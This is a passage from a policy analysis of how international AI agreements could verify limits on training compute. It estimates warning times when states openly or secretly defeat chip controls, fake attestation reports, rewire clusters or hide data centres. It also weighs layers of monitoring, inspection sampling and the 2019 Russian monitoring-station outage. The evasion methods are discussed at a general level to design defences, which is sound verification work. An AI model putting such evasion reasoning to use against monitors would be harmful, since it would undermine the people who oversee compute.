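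A week of silence probably indicates a fault if it comes from a trusted state and a breach if it comes from a distrusted one. Two governments that trust the state to different degrees could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Their disagreement narrows if the state refuses to admit inspectors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways an agreement's rules could treat non-cooperation. The agreement could make it a procedural violation in itself, or the parties could presume that it indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Either way, the parties could act on a refusal without first agreeing how much they trust the state that refused.

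The length of the silence also matters. Delta's record implies roughly a 25 per cent chance of at least one system-wide outage in a month. If every such outage set off the alarm, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of defection from 1 per cent to only about 3.5 per cent. Waiting a week before raising the alarm would filter out most short outages, but a large data centre could pass the 10^24 limit in that time. The verifier would do better to send inspectors on the first day and make no accusation until they had reported or the state had refused them entry.

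### Russia's silent monitoring stations

In 2019, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna stopped receiving some monitoring data and could not easily explain why. The CTBTO operates a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. The network includes 80 stations designed to pick up radioactive material in the air, seven of them contributed by Russia, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

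On 8 August 2019 an explosion occurred near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea. Russia's defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded during a test and that radiation was normal, but officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise. According to a timeline in Krzyzaniak (2019), the two stations closest to the accident, Dubna and Kirov, went offline on 10 August. Three more, at Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo, stopped transmitting on 13 August, leaving two of the seven in contact. By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and filling in the missing data.

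Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov argued instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate over weapons development. The treaty had not entered into force, so the obligation to report was weaker than it should be in an AI agreement.

Many outside experts did not believe the technical explanation. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) quotes arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who observed that the stations most likely to detect the radioactive plume were the ones that were down. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by Lewis's colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop transmitting independently within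 days of each other.

That calculation is strong evidence against coincidence, but it does not show what the common cause was. Russia's defence ministry ran the stations, so either an order or a fault in a shared network could have silenced several of them. Not all the silent stations were close to the explosion, since Bushuev and Lasica place Peleduy and Bilibino in the far east of Russia.

In late August, Russia's weather service listed radioactive isotopes that suggested the explosion involved a nuclear reactor. In October, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea bed (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*). Business Insider reported that DiNanno also accused Russia of shutting off the stations as part of a cover-up.

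That gave Russia a plausible motive, but no published evidence settled whether anyone had ordered the stations turned off. Even if someone had, the purpose would have been to hide a weapons accident, so it would have been wrong to infer from the silence that Russia had tested a nuclear bomb.

The returning stations also showed that a gap in reporting need not be permanent. A covered chip could keep a protected, signed record of its work during a network failure and send it after reconnecting. The verifier could then focus on chips that reconnected without a record or did not reconnect.

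A suspicious government can present an administrative interruption as obstruction. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory. A CTBTO spokeswoman said that transmission had stopped in 2018, after the stations were certified, and resumed in August 2019 once contract negotiations with their operators had finished, according to Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*.

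The CTBTO routinely studies station downtime, and its *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists finding the root causes among the year's highlights. A verifier of AI chips would need the same kind of records, preferably from several years of peaceful operation, before it could judge an unusual gap in reporting with much confidence.

### Breaking the controls without breaking out

A state may also disable monitoring because it fears that the chips pass information to foreign intelligence services, or that a rival could shut down its data centres in a crisis.

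A dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, shows how easily fears of backdoors arise. In July 2025, only weeks after Washington reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chip had any backdoor.

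China questioned Nvidia about functions its regulator worried the H20 might have, but no treaty covered that chip and China did not defeat any controls. Chips under an agreement might really have such functions, since some of the proposed designs report their location or stop working without a licence. A government that found something it did not understand in those chips might disconnect a data centre the same day, and a government planning a breakout could give the same reason for disconnecting one.

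The verifier would learn more from what happened to the chips. A government worried about spying could switch them off, or let inspectors monitor them by other means while experts investigated its complaint. A government preparing a forbidden run would need to keep the chips working and unmonitored.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including features built into the chips, power sensors, staff interviews and national intelligence. A state that objected only to the functions inside the chips could disable those and leave the power sensors running. If it removed every layer at once, it would find it much harder to present this as a protest against one of them.

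Unlocking chips for fear of a remote shutdown is a harder case. Suppose that a country's banks and hospitals depend on fail-closed chips, and its government unlocks them because it expects a rival to withhold licences. Its data centres would keep running at full power, as they would in a breakout. The government might intend only to keep essential services working, but it could later change its mind and use the unlocked chips for a prohibited run. Other parties would therefore have reason to insist on inspections even if they believed its explanation.

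### Sharing control of the licences

An agreement could reduce that fear by preventing any single government from issuing or withholding licences on its own. In the *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo, governments would decide the rules together, and updates to the firmware that enforces them could require signatures from several parties. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

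The effect depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing, but if one signature were enough, either could license its own breakout. If five parties held keys and any three could issue a licence, neither rival could cut off the other alone or license itself without two partners. Any three keyholders could still together cut off a rival or license a breakout, so the parties would probably argue hard over who held the other three keys.

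A political deadlock could also halt compliant data centres by stopping the keyholders from issuing licences. The keyholders could guard against this by signing licences further in advance, but a state that cut contact could then run its chips for longer on the licences it already held.

Shared control would make an open defeat stronger evidence of defection by removing one innocent reason for it. In the earlier example, a complying state had a 1 per cent chance each month of going silent for a week. If shared control prevented enough protests to reduce that chance to 0.2 per cent, a week's silence would raise a 1 per cent suspicion of defection to 82 per cent instead of 48.

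To address fears of espionage, the flexHEG memo proposes that each chip check the rules locally, which it says would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Updates would be broadcast to the chips. A chip that only receives broadcasts sends no regular reports, so the verifier might not notice if its owner openly defeated the controls. For early warning, the chip would have to send at least a brief signed message at regular intervals, confirming that its controls were intact without revealing anything about its work.

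## How much warning an open defeat gives

Once a verifier has ruled out a fault and concluded that a state is breaking out, the other parties have until that state finishes its prohibited system to respond. That time depends on how much work the state has left. If its chips are fail-closed, it must defeat the controls on enough of them, rebuild them into a cluster that can train a single model, and complete the training run.

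### The calculation

warning time = defeat time + rebuild time + training time − detection time

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

detection time = reporting interval + grace period + time to judge the alarm

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. The grace period is how long the verifier waits before treating a late report as missing. Detection time includes the full reporting interval because a state can choose to break the controls just after a report goes out. If it expels the inspectors on the same day, the expulsion reveals the breach sooner, and detection time is only the time needed to judge the alarm.

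The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the fleet performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The state needs 30 days to defeat the controls and 14 days to rebuild the cluster. The verifier needs three days to reach its conclusion: one for the reporting interval, one for the grace period and one to judge the alarm.

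| Size of the run | Training time | Run finishes on | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's limit) | 7 hours | day 44 | 41 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | day 73 | 70 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | day 189 | 186 days |

Better locks matter most when the forbidden run is small, because nearly all the warning for the smallest run comes from the work on the hardware. For the largest run, more than three-quarters of the warning comes from the training itself.

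The rebuild time could be close to zero if the chips stayed in their racks with the network intact. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a network that is unsuitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of chips (128 per group, for example) with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that a training run across many groups produces. A state with 100,000 such chips would have to rewire about 780 groups before it could train on all of them together. If it had to move the chips to a new building, the rebuild could take four months even at the record pace that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites. The warning for a 10^26 run would then be about 176 days.

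The formula should include only the chips that survive. If the state ruined half its chips while trying to unlock them, a 10^26 run would take 58 days instead of 29, and the warning would grow to 99 days.

The formula omits some work a real project would need, such as preparing data, restarting failed runs, and refining and testing the finished model. This work would lengthen the warning unless the state had done it in advance or could do it while unlocking the chips.

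### Does the alarm come before training?

In the example, the verifier reaches its conclusion on day 3 and the state cannot start training until day 44. That gives at least 41 days' warning before any forbidden training, as supporters of chip controls would hope. But this assumes that the chips are fail-closed, that the state unlocks all of them before it starts training, and that it has not practised beforehand.

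With report-only chips in an intact cluster, the state can start training on day 0. It would finish a 10^24 run in seven hours, before the first report was due, so the other parties would have no warning. A 10^26 run would give them 26 days of warning, but the state would have done about a tenth of the training by the time the verifier reached its conclusion.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that detecting a run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning", because shutting down the data centre would not remove the copies. He therefore wants chips to attest continuously, or at least during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

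An early agreement would probably have to accept this weaker position, because the built-in locks that Ansari reviews are still years away. Until those locks are ready, the chips would not delay a state, though network limits and the inspectors' presence could.

Even with fail-closed chips, the warning for the smallest run would be 41 days only if the state waited until it had unlocked all 100,000 chips, which it has no reason to do. At a rate of 100,000 chips in 30 days, it would unlock about 3,300 a day and have 10,000 after three days, enough to finish a 10^24 run in another three. If those chips needed no rewiring, the warning would be about three days.

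A state could also start a larger run on the first batch of chips and add the rest as it unlocked them. If its training software could use the new chips without delay and none needed rewiring, a 10^26 run would finish around day 44 instead of day 59. Training would already have begun by the time the verifier reached its conclusion.

### Prepared breakout

A state may spend much of the 30 days learning how to defeat the controls. It could do this earlier and in secret, on a few chips it had reported as broken. A state that made its own chips might practise on some it had never declared.

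If learning the method takes 25 days and applying it to the whole fleet takes five, a state that learns the method in advance cuts the warning for a 10^26 run from 70 days to 45, and for a 10^24 run from 41 days to 16. If the state has also rehearsed the rewiring and can do it in two days, the warning for the 10^24 run falls to about four days.

Under the definitions used here, the secret tampering is the first prohibited step, so breakout time and detection time both start then, perhaps years before the open break. The time spent preparing adds equally to both, so it cancels out when detection time is subtracted from breakout time. The difference is the interval between the verifier's conclusion and the finished system, which secret preparation shortens.

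The amount of warning also depends on the type of weakness. If the state has to work on every chip by hand, unlocking the fleet still takes time, though practice helps somewhat. If it finds a flaw that every chip shares, it might unlock the whole fleet almost at once. A treaty designer should therefore ask how long the second chip would take to defeat, as well as the first.

Nuclear inspectors routinely assume that a state has prepared before it diverts nuclear material. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's planning assumes that the state already has secret facilities to process the material, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the weapon's other components. An AI verifier would likewise assume that the state already had a working method for defeating the chip controls, finished training code and the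 cables it needed, and would estimate the warning time from how fast the state could apply the method.

### What shortens the warning

The table starts with the 5 × 10^26 run, changes one input at a time, and then changes all of them together. The defeat, rebuild and detection times are the same as before.

| Change | Training time | Warning, fail-closed | Warning, report-only |
|---|---|---|---|
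| None | 145 days | 186 days | 142 days |
| Algorithms three times as efficient | 48 days | 89 days | 45 days |
| An existing model supplies four-fifths of the training | 29 days | 70 days | 26 days |
| A million chips instead of 100,000 | 14 days | 55 days | 11 days |
| All three | 23 hours | 42 days | none |

A threefold gain in efficiency takes about a year, according to the estimate that MIRI's drafters cite. They expect algorithms and data to improve further before any agreement takes effect.

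Existing models give a state a head start because their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easy to copy. A state with a strong model may only need to train it further or refine it. The example fleet would reach 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI summary's limit for post-training, in 42 minutes. Barnett and Scher include among their open questions how dangerous a model could become through post-training or by computing for longer when it answers.

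A country could plausibly have a million AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China. If each of those 1.12 million chips matched an H100 and all could work on one run, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. The run should take longer than that, because many of the chips may be slower and they are probably spread over many sites.

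A larger fleet also takes longer to unlock if the state has to work on each chip, and it speeds up a single training run more than it speeds up research. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. If the state needs many experiments and new ideas to reach its goal, the training formula will underestimate the time required.

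Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous systems need less computing, controls on known facilities will hold up better than the search for hidden ones. Verifiers monitor each declared chip individually, so they can notice tampering however small the forbidden run is. But they may notice it too late. With all three changes in the table, the verifier of the report-only chips still reaches its conclusion on day 3, two days after the state has finished.

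Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a much more extreme case. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause in 2035, once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. By then both countries would have far more chips. They would also know of powerful algorithms, because companies could continue their research but would have to publish it, and an international body would ban the algorithms it considered too dangerous. A defector could start using all the banned algorithms at once, and Forethought warns that a single project could then have superintelligence within a week.

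That figure does not apply to a state breaking a 10^24 limit today, because the state would start with weaker AI and no published collection of banned methods. It also depends on AI systems being able to improve their successors very quickly, which is disputed. But growing chip stocks are already a problem for a long pause, and the argument adds to it because banned methods accumulate too.

### Choosing reporting intervals and licence lengths

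More frequent reports shorten detection time. With monthly reports, and the same two days for the grace period and the judgement, detection could take 32 days, while a state with report-only chips would finish a 10^26 run in 29. Weekly reports would leave 20 days of warning and daily reports 26, so moving from monthly to weekly gains far more than moving from weekly to daily.

No practical reporting interval gives useful warning of a seven-hour run. Even if the chips reported every minute, people would have to judge the alarm and act on it within hours. Against runs this short, the parties would have to rely on measures that delay the state, such as locks, slow network connections or smaller clusters.

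Frequent reports also reveal more about the state that sends them. Daley warns that a series of attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Other governments could combine this information with satellite images and hiring records, or store it and analyse it later with better AI. States that fear this will try to restrict what the reports contain, which leaves the verifier less certain and more likely to ask for more access. Daley proposes testing in advance how much a monitoring system leaks, and letting the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. A short message confirming that a chip's controls are intact would leak less than a record of the chip's work, but its timing could still reveal an outage.

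Licence length also matters because a state that cuts contact just after renewing its licences can keep using its fail-closed chips until those licences expire, without defeating any controls. During that time, the chips offer no more protection than report-only chips. The next table shows the longest licence that keeps the computing done in this period below a given total, at the speed and utilisation assumed above.

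| Chips that can work together | Longest licence for 10^24 FLOP | Longest licence for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A licence of a few days, as Petrie proposes for the embedded off-switch, would suit a cluster of 10,000 chips under the MIRI draft's limit but would be much too long for 100,000 chips. A seven-hour licence, however, would shut down a compliant data centre whenever it lost contact for a working day. Hospitals and banks would reasonably object, and a government that feared being cut off would have another reason to unlock its chips.

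The parties could ease this conflict by giving small clusters long licences and large ones short licences. A hospital with 100 chips could safely have a licence lasting months. But this works only if the state cannot combine many small clusters into one run, so the agreement would also need to limit connections between sites.

They could also stagger the expiry dates. If every chip has a week-long licence and one-seventh of the fleet renews each day, the state can never act when all its licences are new. Its chips stop working gradually over the week, and it gets roughly half as much computing before the licences run out as it would if they all expired together.

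A chip could report more often than it renews its licence, for example every hour on a licence that lasts three days. The verifier would learn of a break quickly, and compliant data centres could keep running through a long outage. However, a defecting state could also keep computing for up to three days, during which 100,000 chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

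For nuclear safeguards, the IAEA assumes that a state needs roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, to make a first bomb. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the state would take to turn its material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

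These estimates guide how quickly inspectors should be able to detect missing material. The IAEA's timeliness goal is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but that the IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

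Inspection timing is a poor match for the most dangerous material. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors might meet their one-month goal and still be three weeks late. More frequent checks would help, but it is safer for the state to hold little of the material. The MIRI draft has a similar fallback for chips. If the verifier cannot establish what some hardware is doing, the state must switch it off and allow continuous checks that it stays off.

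The United States and its partners set the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that it would need two or three months. Iran agreed to operate fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to keep a much smaller stock of enriched uranium. Experts could calculate how much time each limit added, because physics determines how much work enrichment takes. After producing the uranium, Iran would have needed more time to make a weapon from it.

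An AI agreement could work backwards in the same way, but training time alone could not provide a year's warning. On the assumptions used above, making a 10^26 run take a year would mean limiting a state to about 8,000 H100-equivalents able to work together, or about 80 for a 10^24 run. Limits that low would defeat the MIRI draft's aim of keeping today's AI in widespread use. Most of the year would have to come from the time needed to unlock and rebuild the hardware, which nobody has measured because the chips do not yet exist.

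### No fixed amount to measure against

The deeper problem is that AI has no counterpart to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Scher and colleagues chose a low training limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system. On the example fleet, a 10^25 run would take three days and a 10^27 run more than nine months. An estimate of warning time is of little use if the parties don't know which size of run to worry about.

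The nuclear figures are also approximate, since a skilled designer can make a bomb with less material. But they have stayed useful for decades, whereas the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A treaty could assign a conversion time to a cluster of chips, as the IAEA does to plutonium, but its parties would have to keep revising the number.

Training is also only one way to gain capability. Daley points out that reasoning models can do new things when they compute for longer, without a new training run. He considers training compute a reasonable warning indicator for now, but not a permanent substitute for measuring capability.

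Even the choice of which clusters to monitor has needed correction. The MIRI draft originally defined them by speed and connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit after a study of how a state might spread a training run over many small sites. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used by AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, now also counts.

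It is also less clear when an AI breakout has succeeded than when a nuclear one has, because a nuclear breakout ends with a bomb. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats a follower as having broken out once it overtakes the paused leader. But in one of its simulations, the follower overtakes the leader, and the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. Whether the follower's temporary lead mattered would depend on what it could do with it.

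A fixed target like the one-year target used for Iran would also become outdated, because the follower's catch-up time in the same model shrinks as the pause continues. The paper suggests a deadline that tightens over time, an earlier end to the pause, or additional safeguards.

Barnett and Scher list the necessary length of breakout time as an open question, and the answer is partly political. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often an earthquake might resemble an underground test, but not how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

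## How much warning a hidden defeat gives

If a state defeats its chip controls secretly, the verifier keeps receiving valid reports and has no missing message to investigate, so discovery depends on evidence from outside the chips. In the open example, the verifier needed three days to conclude that a breakout was under way. Here it may need months, or it may learn of the breakout only when the state unveils a finished system.

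The valid reports can also mislead. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is attempting a breakout, and believes that four out of five such attempts would set off an alarm. If no alarm comes, it will lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. But if the state can fake every report, the lack of an alarm is no evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 10 per cent. The verifier might then cut back inspections when it most needs them.

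MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes a "covert adversary", an owner who agrees to monitoring but exploits any gap that carries little risk of detection. The verifier has one advantage over such an owner, who loses if caught cheating even once. The verifier can therefore rely on several imperfect methods, as long as they don't all fail together.

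### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues designed six layers of verification so that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. One layer relies on the chip, two on devices around it and three on people. The framework covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller projects may escape it. It comes from a 2025 working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews but had not been formally peer reviewed.

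| Layer | What the verifier obtains | Dependence on the chip | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the code and data used | Complete | Any work done after the state has defeated those features |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | Low | Work whose traffic does not cross a tap or that the verifier cannot decrypt |
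| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use and temperature | Low | Work small enough to fall within the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | None | A project with a small, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Answers that reveal a violation by accident | None | Staff who lie well or know too little |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and data from computer networks | None | A project with strong counter-intelligence |

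A hidden defeat means the first layer has already failed. Baker and colleagues think the next generation of AI chips is unlikely to be secure enough to prevent this. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data inside a processor. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a verifier that learned of such a flaw might have to rely on the other five layers for years.

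### Power and network measurements

Sensors outside the chip let the verifier compare a state's declared work with the physical effects of what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues list three signs of undeclared work: the declared tasks take longer than they should, the chips use more power than those tasks need, or the detailed pattern of power and other readings does not match those tasks. A state that has faked its chips' reports would separately have to make these sensors give misleading readings.

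The sensors' main weakness is imprecision. If the verifier could account for a fleet's computing only to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), up to 5,000 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed in a fleet of 100,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days, but would need about 19 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Sensors are therefore much better at exposing a large hidden run than a small one.

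Network taps give more detail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system whose records could show which hardware ran each pass of data through a model, and when. A verifier that became suspicious in month six could then examine the records from month one.

However, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips to capture all communication between them. Precise monitoring might also require one device per chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

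### People who know

A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the technicians who maintain the data centres. Tampering with the chips would involve yet more people.

Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a month is then 25 per cent for a project of 287 people and 2 per cent for a project of 20. A state can therefore reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the project small, and Baker and colleagues warn that this will become easier if AI takes over more of the research.

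Staff also have to know they are taking part in a violation. An engineer at a declared data centre may assume the government has approved the work. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the verifier, so they can compare it with their daily work. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and financial rewards might encourage them to come forward.

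Interviews can work even when nobody wants to report anything, because a group that has agreed on a false story may tell it inconsistently. How well this works depends on how well people lie. More reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies do not need the suspected state's cooperation to detect a violation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence, particularly if the agency will not reveal its sources, so one government could be certain of a breakout while the treaty's members remained divided.

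These three layers are less independent than the framework suggests. A small, carefully vetted team leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer people to interview and fewer targets for foreign spies, but it would not affect power sensors or network taps.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

Baker and colleagues do not count inspections as a separate layer, but several layers need them. A tamper-evident chip is of little use unless someone looks for the evidence, and nobody can examine every chip in a large fleet. If inspectors choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

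chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of chips that the state has altered and n is the number inspected. Each chip the inspectors draw has a 1 − p chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all n are unaltered is (1 − p)^n. The formula assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample and that inspection recognises every altered chip.

If the state has altered 1 per cent of its chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If it has altered 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The next table applies the formula to a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that inspectors recognise only one in ten of the altered chips they sample, instead of all of them.

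| Share altered | Training possible in a year | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 chips | Chance with 300 chips if inspectors recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10^26 FLOP | 36 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 299 | 95% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 3,000 | 26% | 3% |

Sampling works well against a large hidden run because the state has to alter thousands of chips. It works much less well against a run just above the MIRI draft's limit, which would need only a hundred altered chips if the state could wait a year. Inspectors can make up for this by sampling repeatedly. If they examined a new random sample of 300 chips every month and recognised every altered chip in it, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the hundred within the year.

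A larger sample does not help if inspectors are looking for the wrong thing. If a state has exploited a flaw that leaves no physical trace, inspectors might examine all 100,000 chips and pass every one. Before relying on the formula, the verifier would need to alter some chips itself and test whether its inspectors can detect the changes.

### The chance of finding out in time

Suppose a secret project lasts C months, and the verifier discovers it at a constant rate h per month. A rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of discovery in any month. The chance that the project is still secret after t months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Discovery after t months gives C − t months of warning, and discovery after the project has finished gives none. Averaging over all the possible dates gives:

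expected warning = C − (1 − e^(−hC)) ÷ h

The chance of no warning is e^(−hC).

Monthly inspections of 300 chips would produce a rate of 0.10 if the state had altered 0.1 per cent of its fleet and inspectors recognised one altered chip in three. If they recognised one in ten, the rate would be 0.03. Rates from independent sources of evidence add together, so five sources with a rate of 0.02 each would also give 0.10. The table compares rates of 0.10 and 0.03, for a twelve-month project, with the earlier open-defeat example. The last column assumes that other parties need three months to respond, as in the report's first timeline.

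| Case | Average warning | Chance of no warning | Chance of at least three months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open defeat of fail-closed chips, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 186 days (6.1 months) | 0% if the inputs are right | 100% if the inputs are right |
| Hidden defeat, h = 0.10 | 5.0 months | 30% | 59% |
| Hidden defeat, h = 0.03 | 1.9 months | 70% | 24% |

At the higher rate, the average warning is only about a month shorter than in the open case. But that average combines projects that the verifier discovers early with the 30 per cent that it does not discover in time, so a government planning its response cannot count on it. The warning from an open defeat is more dependable, though only for a large run on chips that are hard to unlock. With report-only chips and a small run, an open defeat might also give no warning.

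The projects in the table may also differ greatly in size. To complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, a state would have to secretly use about 40 per cent of the fleet. If inspectors sampled 300 chips a month, about 120 of them would be altered. A discovery rate of 0.03 would then mean that inspectors recognised only one altered chip in 4,000. For a run this large, either the inspections work and the verifier probably finds out in the first month, or they hardly work and the verifier has to depend on sensors, staff and spies.

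In practice the rate of discovery would not be constant. Suppose the chance of no warning is still 30 per cent. If discovery can happen only in the first half of the project, perhaps because people are most likely to notice the tampering itself, average warning rises to 6.7 months. If it can happen only in the second half, because the growing project attracts attention, the average falls to 2.5 months. A verifier should therefore put particular effort into finding the preparations.

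The first sign of a hidden project may also be too weak to act on. If the verifier needs two months to confirm a finding, the average warning in the h = 0.10 case falls from 5.0 months to 3.7, and the chance of no warning rises to 37 per cent. Installing taps and cameras before the agreement begins could shorten the confirmation period, because investigators would already have records to check.

A long pause makes the problem worse because growing computing power, *Agreements Have a Clock* argues, lets a secret project reach the paused frontier sooner. If a project took six months instead of twelve and the discovery rate stayed at 0.10, the average warning would be 1.5 months and the chance of no warning would be 55 per cent. The verifier would have to double its discovery rate to bring that chance back to 30 per cent.

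More intensive monitoring costs more. According to the same paper, countries can sustain an agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In one of its examples, that condition holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

### Could a state keep a whole project secret?

A state might run its prohibited project outside the declared data centres, on chips it never declared or had falsely reported as broken. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If the verifier had a 90 per cent chance of catching forbidden work in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret one, the cheater would use a secret one and face about a 30 per cent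 chance of being caught. A state could also split the work between declared and secret data centres and keep each part small.

Specialists treat the search for covert projects as a separate task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, sorts 28 verification mechanisms by target, with covert projects in their own group. Published estimates of how well the search would work differ, partly because they rest on different assumptions about the treaty.

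Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable by outsiders if nobody is trying to hide them. These draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites can pick out their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

The 10,000 figure is based on a single open study. Its image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is hiding a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out the existence of one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to conceal. Even the smallest of these could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within days.

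Ownership records put a rough upper limit on how many chips a secret project could hold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. A single secret project is very unlikely to hold them all, but a treaty would begin with many chips unaccounted for.

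MIRI is more optimistic about the related danger that a state spreads training over many small sites. In its April 2026 analysis, MIRI used a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments. It estimates that the added memory limit would nearly double the cost of evasion and force the state to use five times as many sites. The state would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would visit each one. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that a state could keep this secret once the parties had located most existing chips, protected whistleblowers and begun challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a party finds suspicious.

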